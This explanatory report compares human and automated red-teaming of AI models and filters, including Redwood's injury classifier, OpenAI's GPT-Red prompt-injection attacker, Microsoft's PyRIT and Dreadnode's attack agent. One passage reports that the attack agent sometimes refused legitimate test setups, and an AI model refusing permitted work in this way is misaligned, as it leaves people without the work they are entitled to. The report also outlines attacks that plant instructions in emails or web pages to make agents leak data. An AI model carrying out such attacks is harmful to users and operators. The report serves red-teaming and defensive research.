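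A controlled test would randomly assign users to the chat page or to a program and give both groups the same number of hours. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) identifies two further problems with such comparisons. Open competitions attract many beginners, so the average participant may not represent a skilled attacker well. Counting attempts is also misleading, because a program may make thousands of low-effort attempts and still find more breaks in a day than a person does.

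### Redwood's failed attacker and its paraphrases

Crucible's automatic check makes its challenges easy to automate. Redwood had no such check when it tried to train a language model to attack its injury filter.

Ziegler and colleagues therefore rewarded the attacker when two classifiers disagreed. Suppose one gives a snippet a score of 0.01 and the other 0.90. At least one of them must be badly wrong, so the attacker earns a reward without anyone reading the snippet. If the text describes an injury, the team has found a break in the first classifier. But the attacker gets the same reward if the text is harmless and the second classifier scored it too high.

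The filter rejected harmless snippets far more often than it missed injuries. In Redwood's final evaluation on about 100,000 ordinary snippets, the original filter rejected roughly 25,000 harmless ones and missed only two injuries. These figures are only a rough guide to what the attacker faced, because the threshold was very strict and nobody had written the snippets to fool the filter. But they help explain why the attacker so often earned its reward with harmless snippets. The attacker's other problem was that its snippets varied little.

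A simpler combination of human and machine work produced thousands of training examples. Redwood gave GPT-3 snippets that people had written and asked it to change the names and details while keeping the main events and any implied injury in the last sentence. The software discarded paraphrases that the injury filter rejected and kept generating more until every original had 5 to 10 that the filter accepted. People then labelled the results.

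| | Handwritten snippets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,492 | 12,514 |
| Share labelled as injuries | 46% | 21% |
| Examples labelled as injuries | About 690 | About 2,630 |
| Examples to label for each injury | 2.2 | 4.8 |

The paraphrases added nearly four times as many descriptions of injuries as people had written, but finding each one took more than twice as much labelling as finding one written by a person. If every original had the same number of paraphrases and harmless originals produced only harmless paraphrases, fewer than half of the paraphrases of injury descriptions still described an injury.

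The selection rule probably contributed to this loss. The filter easily accepts a paraphrase that accidentally drops the injury, but may reject one that makes the injury clearer.

Paraphrasing largely avoided the problem that made the trained attacker fail, because each search started from text that a person had written to contain an injury. However, a paraphrase usually keeps the tactic of the original, so thousands of paraphrases can test the filter on many versions of an implied death without revealing a new way to hide one. Redwood did not report a separate measure of how varied the paraphrases were.

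### Whether an attacker must know more than its target

Redwood's circularity argument about judges also applies to automatic attackers. If an attacker could detect injuries better than the filter, what it had learned could be used to improve the filter. The argument is strongest when the attacker and the filter start from the same pretrained model and learn from equivalent data. To make the filter fail reliably, the attacker has to write snippets that contain injuries and recognise that they do. But if the attacker can learn to recognise those injuries, the filter should be able to learn this too, and would then classify the snippets correctly. The attacker might still succeed by chance, but not reliably.

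One objection is that an injury can be easier to hide in a story than to detect. An attacker can start with a character's death and remove the clues one by one, while the filter has to infer the death from the finished text. An attacker can also generate thousands of versions and keep those the filter misses, even without an explanation for why they work. But in Redwood's paraphrases, the intended injury often disappears during rewriting, which limits this approach.

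A second objection applies to chatbots. The injury filter fails when it misinterprets a text, but a chatbot can produce a harmful reply even if it would classify that reply as harmful when asked to judge it. The attacker model then only needs to find words that change the chatbot's behaviour, and doesn't need any information that the chatbot lacks.

Automatic attackers built since then provide a test. OpenAI's GPT-Red attacks models by indirect prompt injection, planting instructions in emails, web pages or other material that the models read during a task. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI trained it against defending models, rewarding GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and completing their tasks.

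*GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its automatic attacker, also called GPT-Red, had some success against every model it trained against. The researchers also took a dataset of attacks by human red-teamers, removed each attack, and had GPT-Red write a new one for the same situation. GPT-Red's attacks had a substantially higher average success rate than the human ones. However, OpenAI both built the attacker and ran the comparison, and the people hadn't worked alongside GPT-Red with the same time and information. The researchers caution that the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people.

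These results contradict the broadest version of the argument. OpenAI says it trains frontier models directly as attackers so that the attackers benefit from each improvement in reasoning and planning. That would make little sense if an attacker always had to know more than its target. But GPT-Red's attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models as against later ones, so the targets also seem to have become harder to attack.

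Prompt injection is well suited to automation because a program can often check whether the target carried out the planted instruction. In one test of GPT-Red, the attacker tried to make a coding agent leak data in 10 scenarios it hadn't trained on. An attack succeeded if the data left the system, so nobody had to interpret text to judge the result.

The check still has to match the attacker's goal. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that earlier automatic attackers struggled with prompt injection because no single grader could cover everything an attacker might want. OpenAI describes its solution in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). One language model proposes specific goals, such as obtaining a particular kind of illegal advice, and another learns to achieve them. The second model's reward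 combines rules for that particular goal, a general check for harmful content, and a bonus for attacks that differ from earlier ones.

Attacks remain difficult to judge when recognizing harm requires expertise. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a small attacker model that accepts goals in ordinary language. Language models or automatic detectors judged whether its attacks succeeded. The researchers would have preferred human evaluation, but for some goals only a specialist could tell whether the output was really harmful.

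Redwood's argument therefore still holds mainly as a warning about trusting a language model's verdicts. A language model can find failures in a target that knows as much as it does if the outcome is easy to check, but its opinion is weak evidence about whether the target has misunderstood something.

### What operators report

Microsoft's red team uses PyRIT, a free framework it developed from scripts first written in 2022. A security specialist chooses a category of harm and supplies some starting prompts. A language model writes more prompts, PyRIT sends them to the target, and a scoring program rates the replies. PyRIT can use each score to select the next prompt.

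In its announcement of PyRIT, Microsoft (2024) says that in one test of a Copilot product, the team generated and scored several thousand prompts in hours instead of weeks. That time saving is believable given the amount of typing and reading involved, but no second team did the work by hand for comparison. Microsoft also doesn't say how many of the prompts exposed real failures, or how many failures people would have found in the same time. The company says that PyRIT doesn't replace manual testing, which it still uses to find blind spots.

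*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft divides this work. To test an image generator for gender bias, for example, the team submitted each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the resulting pictures by hand. Software can easily handle the repetition, which is tedious for people. With 50 pictures per prompt, the team could estimate how often the model followed a stereotype, such as showing a boss as a man, much better than with a single picture.

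Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models could adequately judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contained hate speech. The team turned to specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. It also has people assess how chatbots respond to users in distress, and it is working with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for those assessments. The team can't automate a test until it has decided what an acceptable reply looks like.

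People also designed attacks that combined several weaknesses. In one operation, the team used prompts in a language with little training data to discover a product's internal functions. It then planted instructions that made the product write a program to run those functions, and used the program to extract private data. The team wrote the prompts by hand, and Bullwinkel and colleagues present the attack as an example of the judgement and creativity that people bring, but they didn't test whether an automatic attacker could have found it.

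OpenAI combines manual and automated testing too. Its own staff set the first priorities, and outside experts then refine or extend them. The company turns some of the results into automated tests that it can repeat on later models. In 2024 it said automatic attackers usually repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work. It also expected model output to become harder for people to judge as models improve, because reviewers will need more knowledge to recognise dangerous output.

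Agents now do much of the work that PyRIT left to specialists. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that Dreadnode built. The operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods and more than 450 prompt transformations, runs the attacks, and scores and summarises the results.

In May 2026, Dreadnode reported a test on Meta's Llama Scout, an open model from 2025. The agent pursued 68 harmful goals with 674 attacks, which took about three hours and 7,727 trials. The headline attack success rate was 85%, because the software recorded findings for 573 of the 674 attacks. But the same results list only 401 full successes (59.5%), 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. At least 152 of the findings must therefore come from attacks that the model refused, and the software rated exactly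 152 findings as low severity.

Even that figure relies on an automatic judge, the same language model that wrote the attacks. Operators can reclassify a finding, and the software then recalculates the totals, but Dheekonda and colleagues don't say how many of the 573 findings a person checked. At three minutes each, checking them all would take nearly 29 hours, almost ten times as long as the campaign.

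There was also no group of human experts to compare with the agent. The claim that it reduces weeks of work to hours therefore rests on Dreadnode's experience, and Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that a full assessment would take days. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda, who also helped create PyRIT, said that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, attacks that depend on social context, and new kinds of weakness. This is informed opinion rather than a measurement, and it comes from someone with reason to favour the agent.

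He also said that the agent had sometimes refused to set up legitimate tests because its underlying model treated the goal as harmful, but he didn't say how often. Dreadnode chose a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI for the Llama Scout test partly because of these refusals.

| Evidence | Who built or runs the tool | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* | Dreadnode | Users who chose to work by hand |
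| Microsoft on PyRIT | Microsoft | None |
| *GPT-Red* | OpenAI | Attacks that people had already written |
| Dheekonda and colleagues | Dreadnode | None |

All four accounts come from organisations that built or run the tool, and none of these organisations randomly assigned people to work with or without it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, independently surveyed 23 tools for red teaming and related testing, and its findings suggest that weak validation is common. More than half of the tools that could run tests used AI to score the results, and none of them explicitly supported human scoring as part of the test. A team that uses such a tool may have to arrange validation itself.

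### Choosing how to spend the next hour

Park and colleagues point out that earlier research gives little guidance on which parts of the work to give to AI. A team can make a rough decision by using its own records to estimate how likely each method is to reveal a new tactic and how long people will need to check the results.

The team should first decide who or what can recognise a failure. If a program can reliably check whether data has leaked, validation takes people almost no time. If anyone can read a snippet and spot an injury, each check may take a few minutes. If only a doctor or a member of the affected group can judge the reply, each check may take much longer. When an automatic judge is unreliable, people still have to check its verdicts, including a sample of the attacks it marked as unsuccessful.

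The team's past breaks give an estimate of how often each method finds something new. Let n be the number of breaks that a method has produced, and u the number of those whose tactic appears nowhere else in the team's whole collection. Then u/n is roughly the chance that the next break from that method will use a new tactic. If the next batch should produce b confirmed breaks, the expected return is:

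new tactics per person-hour = (b × u/n) / (h + a × c)

Here h is the person-hours needed to run the batch, a is the number of apparent failures it will produce, and c is the person-hours needed to validate each one. These quantities exclude computer time, but a team with expensive targets can convert the cost of that time into person-hours at its usual rate of pay.

The following figures are invented.

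| | Unaided person | Software varies known tactics | Agent campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks so far (n) | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Breaks whose tactic appears only once (u) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Person-hours to run the next batch (h) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Apparent failures in the batch (a) | 3 | 40 | 40 |
| Confirmed breaks in the batch (b) | 2 | 20 | 16 |
| Expected new tactics | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.6 |

The agent campaign should find the most new tactics, but whether it is the best use of time depends on the cost of validation.

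| Validation time per apparent failure | Unaided person | Software varies known tactics | Agent campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because a program can check it | 0.50 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 3 person-minutes | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 15 person-minutes | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The team should run the agent if a reliable automatic check is available. It should also run the agent if each check takes three minutes, but the agent's advantage over an unaided person is then much smaller. Once a check takes more than about five minutes, the unaided person is the better choice, because validators have to spend too much time on the agent's 40 apparent failures. The team could reduce this work by grouping similar attacks and checking one or two from each group first, although it might then miss a new tactic grouped with familiar ones.

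The estimates are uncertain when there are few breaks. With 5 unique tactics in 20 breaks, the 95% interval for u/n runs from about 9% to 49%, and with 4 in 40 it runs from about 3% to 24%. The agent's lead in the three-minute case could easily be due to chance. Large batches also tend to find fewer new tactics than the formula predicts, because a tactic is new only once. Running small batches and updating the figures after each one is therefore better than committing a whole month to the current leader.

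A developer who already knows the important tactics may want more examples of each for retraining, rather than new tactics. At three minutes per check, varying known tactics gives about 9 confirmed breaks per person-hour, compared with 6.4 from the agent and 1.7 from the unaided person. The team should also count severe failures separately, so that a method that finds many trivial tactics doesn't replace one that occasionally finds a dangerous tactic.

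## Training on assisted breaks

Developers retrain a target model on the breaks that adversaries find. A tool that speeds up the search should also speed up the repairs, but only if training on an assisted break improves the model as much as training on an unaided one. In the most direct comparison so far, which used question answering, training on assisted examples made a model better at two sets of very hard questions and slightly worse at a broad mix of others.

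### Redwood's four filters

Ziegler and colleagues trained four versions of the injury filter, adding one kind of attack to the training data each time. The first version used only ordinary story snippets. The second also used handwritten attacks, the third added GPT-3's paraphrases, and the fourth added tool-assisted rewrites. The researchers removed an ordinary snippet for each attack they added, so every version trained on 166,210 snippets and any improvement came from the kind of data rather than the amount. In the final version, attacks made up 11% of the data and assisted rewrites only 3%.

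| | Original filter | Final filter |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per break, assisted | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes per break, unaided | 20 | 44 |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless ordinary snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

People took about twice as long to break the final filter as the first when they used the tool, and 2.2 times as long without it (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5). The unaided result suggests that the filter hadn't merely learned to resist the tool. But the final filter had also trained on handwritten attacks, and the researchers timed unaided people only against the first and last versions, so the assisted rewrites may have contributed little to the unaided slowdown. The rewrites probably did make further assisted attacks harder, since the time per assisted break rose with every version.

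The researchers also ran each filter on the assisted rewrites that had fooled the others. Later filters missed fewer of them, and the final filter resisted the rewrites aimed at earlier versions. An attack tailored to one filter usually works less well on another, so this result alone would be weak evidence of improvement. But rewrites that fooled the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. The final filter therefore seems to have had fewer weaknesses, most of which the earlier filters shared.

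On ordinary text, three of the filters missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries and the other missed 3. The final filter was no less accurate, despite having 11% less ordinary training data. There were too few misses to tell whether it had become safer in normal use. Detecting even a halving of the failure rate with 80% probability would take about 2.5 million snippets. Ziegler and colleagues also compared the filters at looser limits, where all of them missed more injuries. They still saw no meaningful difference, so adversarial training probably did little to prevent ordinary failures.

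### Redwood's later doubts

Ziegler's Redwood Research post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, gives several reasons to doubt the improvement. The first is that the filter barely learned the assisted examples. At a limit of 0.5, a filter rejects a snippet only if the predicted chance of an injury is above 50%. The final filter, set at that limit, accepted more than 99% of the assisted rewrites that the team had held back for validation. Ziegler and colleagues report that 67% of those rewrites described injuries, so the filter missed nearly all the rewrites it should have rejected.

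This is consistent with the longer break times, because Redwood's evaluation rejected snippets that scored above about 0.0018. If a snippet's score rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the filter starts rejecting it, even though the new score still indicates that an injury is very unlikely. Training seems to have raised the rewrites' scores slightly without teaching the filter to recognise the injuries.

Redwood Research reports that labellers marked 79% of the training rewrites as injurious, while Ziegler and colleagues report 62%. Neither account explains the difference, but Redwood counted "Unsure" labels as injurious during training, so the higher figure may include them. With either figure, a filter that had learned these examples well would have scored most of them above 0.5.

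Redwood Research says the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. The small share of attacks in the data may not have been the main problem. Performance hardly changed when the researchers trained the filter on the attacks three to five times as often, although they didn't record this rigorously. A larger model might learn much more from the same rewrites.

The team also suspects that much of the improvement came from the filter recognising signs of an attack. Repeated word substitution often produces odd prose. The rewrite in Redwood's published session, for example, ended with stray capital letters and a "Lone Wanderer" smuggling people towards a border. About 10% of the ordinary training snippets described an injury, compared with at least 62% of the assisted rewrites, so odd phrasing was good evidence of an injury. With a limit near 0.002, a small increase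 in the filter's score is enough to reject a snippet. A filter that relied on such signs would resist attacks made with the tool but could still miss an injury described in plain prose.

The unaided times are some evidence against this suspicion, because handwritten attacks don't have traces of the tool. But people writing by hand have habits too, and the filter had also trained on their attacks. The rewrites that labellers judged harmless allow a better test. If the final filter rejects them much more often than it rejects normal prose about similar events, and the original filter doesn't, the final filter is reacting to the style. Redwood published the filters and the rewrites, so other researchers could run this test.

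After training, the filter also still missed some blatant injuries, such as Nate Thomas's snippet about exploding eyes. The contractors had mostly supplied borderline injuries, so the training data included few attacks like it. The team doesn't conclude that adversarial training fails, because its own choices during training could explain the weak results.

Redwood also never trained a filter on an equal number of extra handwritten attacks, so its results can't show whether assisted rewrites are better or worse training data than unaided ones.

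### What models learned from drafted questions

Bartolo and colleagues did compare the two. They trained a separate copy of the ELECTRA model on the 2,000 validated questions from each of their twenty settings, then tested every copy on the same question sets. They scored the answers by F1, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. If P is the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives, then:

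F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the correct answer is "Anne of Denmark" and the model answers "Queen Anne of Denmark". Then precision is 3/4, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.86. The researchers averaged F1 over all questions in a test set and reported it on a scale from 0 to 100.

The two hardest test sets came from *Beat the AI*, the 2020 project in which workers had to fool BERT or RoBERTa. The last column of the table is an average over 12 other question sets, known together as MRQA.

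| How workers wrote the training questions | Validated model error rate | F1, set written to fool BERT | F1, set written to fool RoBERTa | F1, average of 12 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, unaided | 0.6% | 28.3 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Adversarial, unaided | 1.9% | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Adversarial, drafts ranked by likelihood, suggested answers | 5.6% | 40.3 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
| Adversarial, drafts ranked by failure, suggested answers | 9.5% | 36.2 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

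Training on likelihood-ranked drafts with suggested answers raised F1 by 6.1 points on one hard set and 3.8 on the other, compared with training on unaided adversarial questions. Ranking drafts by failure produced 1.7 times as many breaks per question but smaller gains. Of the six settings with suggested answers, the two with the highest error rates had the lowest scores on the set written to fool BERT. Choosing an assistant by breaks per hour would therefore have given a developer worse training data for that test.

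Some of these differences may be due to chance, because Bartolo and colleagues report one score per setting with no margin of error. When Kaushik and colleagues trained ELECTRA ten times on the same adversarial questions, the standard deviation of its scores reached 5.6 points on one of these two test sets and 8.1 on the other. Bartolo and colleagues tuned their models for each setting, which may have made the scores more stable, but a difference of one or two points is still weak evidence.

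The gains also seem to depend on the assistant's training data. In both assisted settings in the table, the assistant was trained on questions from *Beat the AI*, the source of the hard test sets. In three other adversarial settings, it was trained only on SQuAD, a standard set of ordinary questions about Wikipedia passages. Workers in those three settings fooled the target more often than unaided workers did, but models trained on their questions scored 27.7 to 31.1 on the set written to fool BERT, compared with 34.2 without assistance. The better assistants may simply have passed on the style of the older adversarial questions. Training a model directly on 2,000 of those older questions would be a useful control.

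*Beat the AI* also includes an easier test set, written to fool a weaker model called BiDAF. Training on the unaided questions gave a score of 53.0 on this set, and training on questions from any of the assisted adversarial settings gave no more than 51.8.

Models trained on unaided questions averaged 58.8 across 12 evaluation sets. All 15 assisted adversarial settings also fell below that score, although the closest reached 58.4. Bartolo and colleagues use this average to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar material, but their breakdown labels six of the sets, including SQuAD, as in-domain. On the six out-of-domain sets, the unaided questions and the best assisted setting both average 55.7. SearchQA, one of the in-domain sets, accounts for much of the overall difference. Models trained on the unaided questions scored 36.6 on it, while those trained on assisted questions scored between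 18.2 and 33.2.

Adding ordinary questions nearly removed the disadvantage. When the researchers mixed 2,000 SQuAD questions into each training set, the unaided average rose to 60.1, and two assisted settings passed it with 60.6 and 61.0. The best of 15 settings could beat the unaided score by 0.9 points by chance, so this is better evidence that assisted questions match unaided ones than that they are superior. The gain on hard questions remained. With the likelihood-ranked drafts and suggested answers from the table, the model scored 43.4 on the set written to fool BERT, compared with 34.1 for unaided questions, and was only 0.4 points behind on the 12-set average.

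Comparing equal numbers of questions leaves out the time that assistance saves. Assisted workers in that setting took a median of 38.5 seconds per question, compared with 61.5 for unaided workers. At those rates, assisted workers could have written about 3,200 questions in the time unaided workers needed for 2,000. Bartolo and colleagues didn't train a model on the larger set, so their results may understate how much assistance helps a team with a fixed number of hours.

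### Adversarial collection without assistance

Some of these effects come from asking people to fool a model and would appear without any tool. Kaushik and colleagues gave their workers no drafts and built three training sets with equal numbers of questions about the same passages: ordinary questions, questions that had fooled BERT, and a random sample of the questions workers wrote while trying to fool it. The table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa models trained on about 11,300 questions of each kind. The last two columns are averages of the scores the researchers report for the 12 MRQA sets.

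| Training questions | Set written to fool RoBERTa | Average of 12 sets | Average after adding 23,100 existing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.4 | 57.5 | 61.4 |
| Random selection from adversarial workers | 31.6 | 55.6 | 60.3 |
| Only questions that fooled BERT | 32.2 | 51.0 | 55.8 |

Nearly all of the gain on the hard set came from having people try to fool the model, whether or not they succeeded. Keeping only the successful questions raised the hard-set score by 0.6 points but lowered the 12-set average by 4.6 points. Developers should therefore be wary of discarding valid questions that the model answered correctly.

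Kaushik and colleagues validated only about a fifth of the questions, so mislabelled ones may have accumulated among the apparent failures, making them worse training data. The questions that fooled BERT also covered a narrower range. In the evaluation samples of 1,130 questions, 50 of them began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary questions. The model was probably good at dates, so workers learned to avoid them. Training a model only on its failures then gives it fewer examples of common questions. The researchers suggested having workers edit existing questions instead of writing new ones, which is similar to working with a drafting assistant.

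The two studies disagree about how training on adversarial questions collected without assistance affects performance on unfamiliar questions. Bartolo and colleagues found that it raised the average across 12 test sets from 52.0 to 58.8, while Kaushik and colleagues found that it usually lowered performance. Bartolo's team had validators check every question and trained on all the valid ones, few of which had fooled the target model. That would explain a smaller loss but not fully explain a gain, because in Kaushik's study even a random selection of the adversarial questions did slightly worse than ordinary questions. The studies also used different passages, target models and amounts of data. A team can't assume that the benefit in either study will carry over to its own task, with or without assistance.

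The number of rounds also matters. Wallace and colleagues compared the groups that faced a fixed model and a regularly retrained one with a third group that had no model to fool. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round. Researchers wrote about 1,000 test examples on the same ten paragraphs without trying to fool any model. For the first four rounds, the model trained on the third group's sentences did best. After 20 rounds, the model trained on sentences written against the retrained model reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on the third group's sentences. People averaged 93.2% on the test.

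Training on the sentences written against the fixed model also gave better results than training on the ordinary ones, but the gain was smaller, so both the adversarial task and the regular retraining helped. Part of the benefit was specific to the model under attack. When the researchers trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same three datasets, the advantage over ordinary data shrank to 16% fewer errors. On two existing test sets of other texts, none of the three methods had a clear advantage.

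Wallace's team paid about twice as much for each adversarial example as for an ordinary one, so a project that stops after a few rounds could pay more for a worse model. Assistance could make each example cheaper, and Wallace's team suggested that future work give adversaries generative models or explanations. Redwood and Bartolo's team tested assistance over much shorter runs, so their results don't show what effect it would have over 20 rounds.

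### Checking the value of assisted data

The most useful check is to test the model on breaks that people found unaided and that were held out of training. If the model improves on new assisted breaks but not on unaided ones, it has probably learned patterns specific to the tool. A second check is to test on breaks found with a tool that wasn't used to collect the training data. For a filter trained on word substitutions, these could be whole snippets drafted by a language model.

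In this invented example, a developer has retrained one copy of a filter on assisted breaks and another on the same amount of extra ordinary data. The following results show one possible disappointing outcome.

| Held-out examples | Original filter | Retrained on ordinary data | Retrained on assisted breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted breaks missed | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| Unaided breaks missed | 100% | 88% | 75% |
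| Breaks from another tool missed | 100% | 91% | 86% |
| Harmless assisted rewrites rejected | 10% | 11% | 60% |

The filter retrained on assisted breaks catches 80% of the held-out assisted breaks but only a quarter of the unaided ones. It also rejects most harmless text written with the tool, which suggests that it is detecting the tool's style. A copy retrained on ordinary data provides a comparison, because every held-out break fooled the original filter and almost any new version will catch some of them by chance. Such chance catches explain roughly half of the improvement on unaided breaks.

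The held-out breaks should come from different people and starting texts than the training data, because one adversary's rewrites can closely resemble each other. Software bugs can also mix the two sets. One in Redwood's tool put 15 rewrites of validation snippets into the training data, too few to affect the results. Finding 100 unaided breaks of Redwood's original filter would take about 33 hours, and the miss rate estimated from them would be uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points either way.

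A fixed set of old breaks can't reveal new tactics, so people should also attack the retrained model. In *IH-Challenge*, paid red-teamers attacked both the original and the retrained version of GPT-5-Mini, which is a good pattern for testing current language models. Some of the attackers should work without the tool, because otherwise the developer can't tell whether the model has become harder to break or the tool has become less useful.

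Developers should mix ordinary examples into the training data and test the model on ordinary inputs afterwards. The right proportion is unclear. Ordinary text made up 89% of the data for Redwood's final filter, while Bartolo's team used equal numbers of SQuAD questions and newly collected ones. Trying two or three proportions takes little work compared with collecting the breaks. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

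Frequent retraining has the best experimental support of these measures, although Wallace's adversaries had no software assistance. It may also reduce the telltale signs in attacks. Redwood Research expects that after enough rounds, attacks that look like attacks would no longer get past the filter, so adversaries would have to write text that resembles ordinary stories. Wallace's team completed each round for all three groups in about a day, so a small project could plausibly retrain every day or two.
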